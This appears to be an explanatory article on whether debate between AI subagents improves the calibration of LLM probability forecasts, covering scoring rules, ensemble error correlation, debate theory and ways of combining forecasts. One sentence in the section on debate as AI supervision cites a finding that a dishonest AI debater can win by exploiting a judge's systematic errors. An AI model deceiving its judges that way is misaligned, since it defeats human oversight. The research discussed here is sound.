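# Do adversarial subagents make AI forecasts better calibrated?

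## What a role-split forecasting system is and how its forecasts are scored

AI forecasting uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely a future event is. A user asks a question with a clear yes-or-no answer, and the program searches for news and data and returns a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 forecast of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch launched three subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The best programs now forecast nearly as well as human professionals.

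A subagent is a call, or a series of calls, to a language model that does one part of a larger system's work. A role-split system is one whose subagents have different jobs. Some of these systems are adversarial. One subagent argues that the event will happen, another argues that it will not, and a judge reads both cases and sets the probability. Trading software made this design popular. The review *Agentic Trading* (2026) uses the open-source program TradingAgents as its example of debate. In that program, a "bull" and a "bear" researcher argue over a trade. By October 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) uses the same structure, modeled on a juvenile court, with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge in a seven-turn debate.

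But popularity is not evidence of accuracy. Anyone relying on these probabilities needs to know whether the arguing improves them or whether several copies of a model just repeat the mistake one copy would have made.

### One question, four set-ups

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 a forecaster faces this question: will the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter? The Office for National Statistics settles it on 13 August. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use this as their model of a well-specified question, because the threshold, the source and the date are all fixed in advance. (The probabilities that follow are invented.)

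The cheapest approach is to call the model once. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots, has published the prompt its own bots use. The model receives the question, some background, the rules for resolving it, a summary of the news and today's date. It writes down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then gives a probability, such as 38%.

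So a single call can already consider both sides. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a more forceful version, a devil's-advocate prompt that has one model make the strongest case for a high probability and then attack every argument it has just made. Separate advocates differ from this only in that neither has to reconcile its case with the other's, and a different call weighs the two cases.

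A same-model ensemble asks the same model the same question several times in separate runs, none of which has access to the others, and averages the answers. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, and small early differences in what a run searches for lead it to different pages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes a system that begins with independent runs like these and notes that their paths can diverge significantly. Five runs on the growth question might return 38%, 52%, 45%, 41% and 49%, for an average of 45%.

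A mixed-model ensemble does the same with models from different developers. If the other two models return 36% and 33%, the average with the first model's 45% is 38%. (Metaculus takes the median when it pools bots into a team, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.)

The role-split system passes work along a chain:

| Subagent | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The question, the resolution rule, the date, a search tool | A dated summary of the evidence |
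| Advocate for Yes | The question, the summary, an instruction to argue for a high probability | A written case for Yes |
| Advocate for No | The question, the summary, an instruction to argue for a low probability | A written case for No |
| Judge | The question, the summary, both cases | One probability |

For the growth question, the researcher might supply April's output figures, some business surveys and the central bank's forecast. The advocate for Yes relies on the surveys. The advocate for No points out that a weaker quarter often follows a strong one. The judge then puts the probability at 41%.

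In this version the advocates cannot search, so the judge never learns a fact the researcher missed. Other designs let agents bring evidence for and against a claim, as in *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025). Other designs don't assign sides. In deliberation, agents read each other's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own. In the *AIA Forecaster* system, a supervisor reads the reasoning from independent runs and looks for where they disagree, so the system is role-split but not adversarial.

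### Scoring a probability

If growth comes in at 0.6% or below, was 41% a good forecast? One outcome cannot settle that, so researchers score many forecasts together. The most common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The judge's 41% forecast contributes 0.168 if the answer is No and 0.348 if it is Yes. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

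Log loss is the mean of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster moves from 90% to 99% on an event that then fails to happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the log loss would be infinite, so benchmark builders usually set a minimum value for q. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses 0.001, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. Both measures are "proper", which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

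Both scores measure a mix of calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A common measure of calibration alone is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

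Forecasters with similar overall accuracy can differ in calibration. Wang and colleagues used 287 questions to test agents built on eight models. The agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly equally accurate, with results equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.173 and 0.181, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.058 and 0.110. Someone who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of being wrong would notice that difference, which barely shows in the Brier scores.

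### Taking a Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into the two qualities plus a term for the difficulty of the questions:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives the formulas for uncertainty, calibration error and resolution. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all questions that resolve Yes. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its questions that resolve Yes. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. Both averages weight each group by its size.

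In an invented example, a forecaster answers ten questions. It gives five of them a 10% chance of resolving Yes, and one does. It gives the other five an 80% chance, and three resolve Yes. Four of the ten questions resolve Yes, so the base rate is 0.4.

- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240
- Calibration error: half of (0.1 − 0.2)² plus half of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025
- Resolution: half of (0.2 − 0.4)² plus half of (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040
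- Brier score: 0.240 + 0.025 − 0.040 = 0.225

Averaging the ten squared errors directly also gives 0.225. For comparison, two other forecasters answer the same questions. One keeps the two groups but forecasts 20% and 60%, the rates at which the events in each group happened. The other forecasts 40% for every question.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
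|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 10% or 80% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.225 | 0.661 | 0.15 |
| States 20% or 60% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0 |
| Always states 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0 |

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that this is the only forecast with perfect calibration and no discrimination. Replacing the original forecaster with it would look like a large improvement on ECE but would make the forecasts worse. A report that a new system is "better calibrated" therefore means little unless we also know how resolution changed.

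The forecaster in the middle row has a Brier score 0.025 better than the original's, but it has learned nothing new about which events will happen. It has only moved overconfident forecasts toward 50%, which a formula fitted to past forecasts can do for almost no money. (The *AIA Forecaster* system ends with such a correction, called Platt scaling.) If reading two forceful opposing cases only makes a judge more cautious, the result may be the same improvement for much more money.

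Overconfidence can also cancel out a forecaster's skill. Siegert constructs a forecaster who gives the true probability for five kinds of event, ranging from 5% to 45%, but says 100% whenever the true probability is 55%. This makes the forecaster's calibration error (0.034) larger than their resolution (0.029), so they score worse than someone who always states the base rate. By contrast, Metaculus found that the top bot and the professionals in its tournament at the end of 2024 were both well calibrated, and the professionals won through better discrimination.

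These components are noisier than the example suggests. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, the standard estimate of calibration error was about a tenth too high on average. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five set-ups on 100 questions in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and warned that about ten questions per bin are too few for stable estimates.

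### Random error and shared bias

Return to the five runs that averaged 45%. Imagine that an ideal reader of all the public evidence would have said 30%. The runs scatter around 45% by about 6 percentage points, and that scatter is random error, which differs from run to run. The 15 points between 45% and 30% are shared bias: every run errs in the same direction. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared distance between the average of N runs and the ideal forecast is

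(shared bias)² + (random error)² / N

With these numbers, the expected squared distance is 0.0261 for a single run, 0.0232 for five runs and 0.0225 for a thousand. Adding runs therefore removes only a small part of the error. Using models from different developers can reduce it further if their biases differ, but these models also rely on much the same public information. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening. The agents found that consensus and treated the few dissenting forecasts as tail risk. On 28 of the 287 questions, no model did better than a constant forecast of 50%, though some of those outcomes may have been surprises that no one could have predicted from the evidence.

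A formula can correct a bias that all runs share if the bias is regular, such as constant overconfidence. But if every run overrates growth on one question and underrates something else on the next, no formula applied to the average forecast can correct the error, because the average contains no sign of it. An advocate for No could be worth adding to counter this irregular kind of shared bias.

Supporters of adversarial roles argue that a role-split system should gain resolution, with the largest gains where independent runs agree and are wrong. In their view, a model asked for a probability tends to settle on one reading of the evidence, and other runs of the same model settle on it too. An advocate told to argue the other side has to find considerations that all of those runs missed, such as the dissenting box-office forecasts, and the judge can then weigh them.

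Splitting roles may add little, because the advocates and the judge are usually the same model under different instructions. They have the same training and often the same evidence summary, so a weak argument that fools one copy will probably fool the judge too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 agents built on one model provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure comes from factual questions about common misconceptions, which may overstate the overlap. But if anything like it holds for forecasting, assigning different roles will not produce independent opinions. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) makes the general point that specialization does not establish that every agent adds predictive information.

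### What to compare a role-split system with

Comparing a role-split system with a single call can't show which of these answers is right, because the role-split system could win just by making more calls. It makes at least four, and averaging several forecasts reduces random error even without separate roles.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, show that comparing a debate with a single model's answer can be misleading. They tested 23 small and mid-sized models on arithmetic, school mathematics and two sets of general-knowledge questions. One model answering alone averaged 80.4% correct, and three copies that debated for three rounds averaged 84.4%. But the debate produced nine answers, and a majority vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also reports near-ties between debate and independent sampling when both have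 the same token budget (tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure and bill a model's work). Neither result concerns forecasting, where there is no right answer for a debater to recognise, but forecasting debates should likewise be compared with an independent ensemble that uses a similar amount of computation.

A comparison at "similar cost" should match methods on total tokens or dollars, because methods that produce the same number of answers can differ greatly in both. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each agent reread the others' answers every round. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov paid $0.10 per forecasting question for an ensemble of three independent runs and $0.23 for a debate among three agents. At those prices, a fair comparison would set the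 debate against an ensemble of about seven runs.

The role-split system and the ensemble it is compared with also need the same evidence. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this condition from Ao and colleagues, who argue that when one system searches or reads more, nobody can tell whether its lead comes from the arguing or from the extra facts. The ensemble should also contain the same models as the advocates and the judge, even if those come from different developers. If one system gets a final calibration formula, the other should too.

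## What theory predicts about shared errors and assigned opposition

An ensemble of independent runs beats a single run only if the runs make different mistakes. Statisticians derived formulas for the size of this gain long before language models existed, and the same formulas show what a role-split system would have to do to gain more.

### How many forecasters an ensemble is worth

Suppose n forecasters answer many questions. On each question, a forecaster's error is the gap between its forecast and the one an ideal reader of the evidence would give. Assume that all the forecasters have the same average error b and the same variance σ² around it, and that any two of them have an error correlation of ρ. (At ρ = 0, one forecaster's error is no guide to another's. At ρ = 1, their errors rise and fall together.)

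The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². An average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the total divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Independent errors would give σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise:

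effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) trace this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. By this measure, ten forecasters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, 1.8 at 0.5 and 1.2 at 0.8.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit (1/ρ) |
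|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, then, the hundredth forecaster adds almost nothing, and neither did the fourth. The average error b is a separate problem:

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

As in the growth example, the bias term b² stays the same however large n is.

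Separate runs of a model have correlated errors across questions, even though no run can read the others. In the growth example, the five runs scattered independently around 45%, but that center was 15 points too high, and on the next question all the runs will be off by some other shared amount. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore split each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, its shared error on the particular question, and the scatter of the single run. The correlation is the fraction of the variance, excluding the overall bias, that comes from the shared error on each question.

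In an invented example, a model's forecasts are 5 points too high on average, its shared error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 12 points, and single runs scatter by 6 points. The correlation between runs' errors is 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 14.3 points for one run, 13.1 for an average of ten and 13.0 for an average of infinitely many. Subtracting the constant 5 points from every forecast would reduce the ten-run error to 12.1. Almost all of the remaining error is shared error that varies by question, which neither more runs nor the subtraction reduces.

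Switching from the mean to the median doesn't help either. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the shared part of the error passes unchanged through any rule whose result rises by x when every forecast rises by x. Getting below that floor requires different forecasters or information that the forecasts don't contain.

Economists had this problem with human-built models. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Their *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986) examined forecasts of US output from four leading econometric models, whose errors had pairwise correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. If the formula above applies, the four models were equivalent to between 1.03 and 1.16 independent ones.

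The four models in that study had little constant bias, and correcting for it made the combined forecasts slightly worse, so their shared errors were the irregular kind that changes from quarter to quarter. Clemen and Winkler also tried to use the correlations by estimating the best weight for each model from past errors. The weights were so unstable that in one extreme case, forecasts of between 3.3% and 8.5% growth produced a combined forecast of −9.0%, when actual growth was 6.8%. A simple average did much better, so estimating weights was a poor substitute for using models whose errors differ.

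### Why disagreement alone doesn't help

There is another way to see what averaging does, and it works for a single question. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the forecasts − spread

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. To prove it, write each error as the forecast's distance from the average plus the average's distance from the outcome, then square and take the mean. The cross terms vanish because distances from an average sum to zero.

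Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% to an event that does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.51. Their average forecast is 70%, and the variance around it is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02. The squared error of the average forecast is 0.51 − 0.02 = 0.49, which equals 0.7².

Instructing forecasters to disagree doesn't reduce the error of their average if the average stays the same. Suppose the three had all said 70%. The squared error of the average would still have been 0.49. Telling one of them to go up to 90% and the other two to come down to 60% creates a spread of 0.02, but it also raises the mean squared error of the individual forecasts by 0.02. Subtracting the spread therefore leaves the error of the average at 0.49.

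Averaging forecasts helps much only if they fall on both sides of the truth. A yes-or-no outcome is either 0% or 100%, and no forecast can go past those limits, but the identity holds for any target, so we can use the ideal forecast instead. In the growth example, the runs averaged 45% and the ideal was 30%. If an advocate for Yes argues for 75% and an advocate for No argues for 15%, their midpoint is still 45%. If the advocate for Yes can credibly argue for no more than 55%, that weaker case alone lowers the midpoint to 35% and removes most of the error.

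This is also why assigning opposite sides doesn't provide the benefit of negatively correlated errors. Armstrong's review *Combining Forecasts* notes that errors would ideally be negatively related so that they cancel, but that forecasts are almost always positively correlated. Two opposed advocates do deviate in opposite directions, but only because of their instructions. Taking the midpoint of their forecasts cancels those deviations and leaves the error the model had before it was assigned a side.

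So a judge that averages the two advocates' forecasts uses extra computation to recover the original forecast. Any improvement has to come from what the advocates write and from the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Debate that leaves beliefs where they were

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, ordinary debate without assigned sides doesn't move agents toward the truth.

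In their model, each agent has a tally for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its tally. It then reads the other agents' answers and adds one to an answer's tally for each agent, including itself, that gave it. If five identical agents each have a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of them do. When exactly three do, the tallies become 6 and 4, and the chance stays at 60%. It rises to 70% if four answer correctly and falls to 50% if only two do, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

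The proof is the same calculation with letters. If the tallies sum to S and the right answer's share is p, its tally is pS. After n agents answer, the expected share is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

In this setting, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Debate therefore makes the agents agree without making them more likely, on average, to be right.

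Voting can improve accuracy without any debate. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-way question, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the improvement people credit to debate. But voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so if each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time. Their guarantee for voting assumes that agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other, and this assumption fails on questions where a model's agents share a strong bias toward a wrong answer.

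Choi and colleagues studied accuracy, but in their model debate makes the expected Brier score worse, because the agents treat one another's random choices as evidence. If each agent's 60% is its forecast, its squared error before the debate is 0.4² = 0.160. After one round the forecast still averages 60%, but it now varies with the agents' random choices. That variance, 0.012, raises the expected squared error to 0.172. All five agents have made the same update, so averaging their forecasts can't remove the added error.

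The theorem applies to a real system only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. Choi and colleagues give counterexamples with three agents in a line and four in a ring. They also extend the result to agents with different beliefs. If all of them read one another and their tallies have equal totals, the group's belief is still a martingale, though an individual's may not be.

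The assumption about counting is harder to defend. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that the proof needs a fixed list of answers and agents that update by counting them. But forecasting agents typically exchange probabilities and reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that in one small model, the reasoning in another agent's message had about twice the influence of its bare answer. In principle, an agent that weighs reasons can be persuaded by one good argument even when it sees four bad arguments for a different answer.

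In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that belief in the right answer drifts upward if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report confidence more accurately and to use what others report. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the tally model, which lets agents re-examine the question for themselves. It shows that belief in the right answer drifts upward if the critique tends to favor that answer.

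Each of these exceptions depends on a condition, and debate can also move agents away from the correct answer. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy mostly stayed flat, as the theorem predicts, but on formal logic one model's average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) models how this might happen, with a bias in individual agents combining with a tendency to conform until the group gets stuck on the biased answer.

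A rival theory, published by Hu and colleagues in 2025, predicts that debate can beat voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes this theory and the martingale result as "seemingly opposing". In the rival theory, agents infer an underlying concept from one another's answers. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) works through a similar model, in which every answer an agent reads multiplies the weight of the concepts that would explain it. Diverse answers can then strengthen a correct idea, while correlated ones entrench a shared misconception. The two theories disagree less than they seem to, because in both, debate helps only when something gives right answers more influence than wrong ones. Similar agents with similar errors don't provide that advantage.

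### An advocate's case as selected evidence

The theorem doesn't apply to assigned sides, because the advocates don't update and the judge reads two cases that would oppose each other whatever the truth was. We therefore need to work out separately what a judge can learn from an advocate.

An advocate assigned to argue for No presents only the evidence it has that favors No. It would have written a case whether or not No was likely, so the existence of that case is no reason to lower the probability. The judge can still learn from facts or arguments it didn't already have, and from how good a case the advocate was able to make.

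An advocate's facts should change the judge's forecast only if the judge hasn't already accounted for them. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), make this easy to show because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Suppose the judge in the growth example starts at 45%, which is −0.20 in log-odds. The advocate for No points out that a weak quarter often follows a strong one. If the judge had overlooked this, and it is worth −0.65, the judge moves to −0.85, or 30%. If the judge had already taken it into account and started at 30%, the advocate's case adds nothing and the judge should stay there. A judge that counts the point again falls to 18%. Well-written repetition can therefore make a good forecast overconfident, and two advocates who repeat the same summary give the judge many chances to make this mistake.

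The strength of an advocate's case can be informative even when the judge can't check every fact in it. For example, an advocate for No might find a strong case for 80% of events that don't happen and 40% of those that do. A judge that starts at 45% should then go down to 29% after a strong case and up to 71% after a weak one. Its forecasts still average 45%, but they are now higher on average for events that happen than for those that don't, and its expected Brier score improves from 0.248 to 0.206.

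(This too is a martingale, and it is easy to confuse with the one in Choi and colleagues' theorem. A rational judge never expects, before reading, that its probability of Yes will go up or that it will go down. But it does expect to end up giving more probability to whatever turns out to be true. In the tally model even that doesn't happen.)

Now suppose the advocate is fluent enough to write a strong-looking case 80% of the time whether or not the event happens. Because the apparent strength of the case doesn't depend on the facts, the judge learns nothing from it and should stay at 45%.

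*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held. When those beliefs are right, this makes false positions harder to defend, but it is a problem on the questions where an ensemble most needs help. If a model wrongly leans toward Yes, its advocate for Yes will write the better case, and the judge will get a stronger argument for the model's original error than against it.

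### Neglected reasons and shared blind spots

Supporters of opposition still have a strong argument that an advocate may find reasons that ordinary runs miss. Suppose a consideration should lower the forecast by 15 points but comes up in only 2% of ordinary runs. The chance that it comes up at least once in ten runs is 18%. If it comes up in one of the ten, the average forecast falls by only 1.5 points. The expected shift is 2% of 15 points, or 0.3 points, however many runs we average.

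An advocate for No has a reason to keep looking. If the instruction raises the chance of finding the consideration to 50%, and the judge gives it full weight when it appears, the expected shift is 7.5 points. Averaging can't match this, however many runs it includes. The advantage comes from directing the search toward reasons the model usually neglects, and from giving one good reason more weight than the nine runs that missed it.

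Assigned opposition can make a forecast worse when the ensemble was already right. The advocate for Yes will find arguments even for an event whose true probability is 3%, and if they move the judge from 3% to 10%, its expected Brier score rises by 0.0049. Correcting the growth forecast from 45% to 30% would lower the expected score by 0.0225, enough to offset four or five needless changes of that size. But someone preparing for a rare disaster may care a good deal if its forecast probability triples.

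The argument from search depends on the 50%, and on the judge. Both are doubtful when the advocates and the judge are copies of one model reading one summary. Whether opposition can work then depends on where the shared error comes from:

| Source of the shared error | What opposing advocates can do |
|---|---|
| The deciding fact is in neither the summary nor the model's training | Nothing, unless they can search for it |
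| The fact is available, but ordinary runs rarely think of it | Find it and show it to the judge |
| Ordinary runs consider the fact but give it the wrong weight | Press the point, to a judge inclined to make the same mistake |

An instruction to argue the other side clearly addresses the problem only in the middle case. The box-office case belongs in the last row because the agents had seen the dissenting predictions. An advocate could have quoted those predictions at length, but a judge built on the same model would have had the same reasons as the agents to dismiss them.

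Research on debate as a way to supervise AI systems has found similar conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems, found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. If the critic and judge are copies of one model, they fail the first condition unless the critic's role makes it better at this. The second is hard to meet in forecasting, because a judge can check whether a survey exists but can't test how much it should count. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, a risk that a more varied panel of judges may reduce.

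Missing facts require a different remedy. Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzed experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Advocates who work from the same summary are an extreme case. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that agents' errors become less correlated if each agent receives some evidence that the others lack. An advocate with its own search tool might bring the judge such evidence, but two agents with different documents and no assigned sides might do so just as well.

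## How the rule for combining forecasts changes calibration

A forecasting system with several agents has to combine their forecasts into one probability. The rule it uses can change calibration even when the agents' forecasts stay the same.

### Seven rules for the same three forecasts

Suppose three agents put the chance of an event at 2%, 20% and 30%. Common rules turn those numbers into anything from 4% to 28%. (The weights and the values of a, A and B are invented.)

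| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σ pᵢ | 17.3% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 20% |
| Weighted average | Σ wᵢpᵢ, with weights that sum to 1 | 13.5%, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ |
| Average of log-odds | (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), converted back to a probability | 11.5% |
| Extremized mean | pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where p is the mean | 4.2%, with a = 2 |
| Platt-scaled mean | New log-odds = A + B × old log-odds | 28.1%, with A = 0 and B = 0.6 |
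| Judge | None | Whatever the judge picks |

Statisticians call the mean and the weighted average "linear opinion pools". *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this approach back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. The median ignores how far away the outer forecasts are, so the agent at 2% could have forecast 19% without changing the result. The average of log-odds responds strongly to forecasts near 0% or 100%, because on that scale the step from 20% down to 2% is longer than the step from 20% up to 70%.

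Extremizing multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a factor *a*, which moves the forecast away from 50% if *a* is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by *B* and adds a shift, *A*, to correct for a forecaster who generally leans toward Yes or No. Both *A* and *B* are estimated by logistic regression on past forecasts and outcomes. *B* is below 1 for overconfident forecasters and above 1 for underconfident ones.

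A judge combines forecasts without a fixed formula. It reads the agents' reasons as well as their numbers, and it can pick a probability outside the range of their forecasts, which no mean, median or log-odds average can do. But a judge is another call to a language model, with its own random error, and its calibration can be measured only by scoring its forecasts.

### Three agents at 70%

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and three agents each forecast 70% after reading evidence. The mean, the median and the average of log-odds are all 70%. Whether 70% is the right combined forecast depends on what each agent read.

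If all three read the same survey and nothing else, the second and third forecasts add nothing, and the answer is 70%. If each agent read something different, and the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the log-odds add up:

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ (agent's log-odds − prior log-odds)

The prior of 50% is 0 in log-odds and each forecast of 70% is 0.85, so the total is 2.54, or 93%.

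The right adjustment also depends on the prior. If events of this kind happen 90% of the time, an agent that says 70% has found evidence against this one, and three such agents with independent evidence imply a probability of only 14%. Extremizing their average away from 50% would move it in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines extremizing as a move away from the prior. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme by this definition than a 30% one, although 40% is closer to 50%.

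No formula that uses only the three forecasts can distinguish shared evidence from independent evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random from the basket is flipped and lands heads, the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, the best combined forecast is 4/5.

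A judge could do better than a formula here, because it can check whether the agents cite the same survey. But when every agent works from one researcher's summary, we already know without a judge that most of the evidence is shared, so the right answer is close to 70%.

### Why the mean of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

The case of separate flips also shows what is wrong with the mean. Each forecaster says 67% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, and each is perfectly calibrated. Their mean is not:

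| What the two forecasters saw | How often | Mean forecast | Share of coins that are two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

The mean forecast is too low at 67% and too high at 33%. Its Brier score (0.139) is still better than either forecaster's alone (0.167) because it uses two flips instead of one. A combination that gave 80% after two heads and 0% otherwise would lower the score to 0.100.

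Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not extreme enough.

Under the Brier score, a calibrated forecaster who says p should expect a squared error of p(1 − p). When calibrated forecasters disagree, this expected error is higher for their mean forecast than for their individual forecasts on average, by exactly the spread. But averaging lowers the actual squared error by the same amount, so the mean is more accurate than its probabilities imply, by twice the spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives this result for a family of scoring rules. In the coin example, the mean's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.194, but its actual score is 0.139, and the difference is twice the average spread of 0.028.

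### When extremizing helps and when it does harm

If averages are underconfident, moving them away from 50% should help. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the averages of human crowds need this. One reason is that the probability scale is bounded. If the right forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so errors pull the mean toward 50% even when they are equally common in both directions. This doesn't affect the median, or arguably the average of log-odds. The other reason is that sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they haven't seen all the evidence. If everyone says 60% on the basis of different information, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. This second effect leaves every kind of average too close to 50%.

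Baron and colleagues looked for the best exponent on 80 two-option questions from the first year of a study in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events. For people who rated themselves as more expert, the best exponent for the mean forecast was 2.43, which lowered the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For those who rated themselves as less expert, it was 3.08, which lowered the score from 0.196 to 0.139. An exponent of 3.08 turns 70% into 93%, the same increase as for three agents with independent evidence. The best exponents for the median forecasts were smaller, as expected from the argument about the scale. The improvements in Brier score are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponents on the same questions they scored.

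Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a related formula with one fitted parameter in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using data from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that extremizing has performed well in practice but raises a concern about the freedom to choose the factor, since the best value on past questions may not suit new ones.

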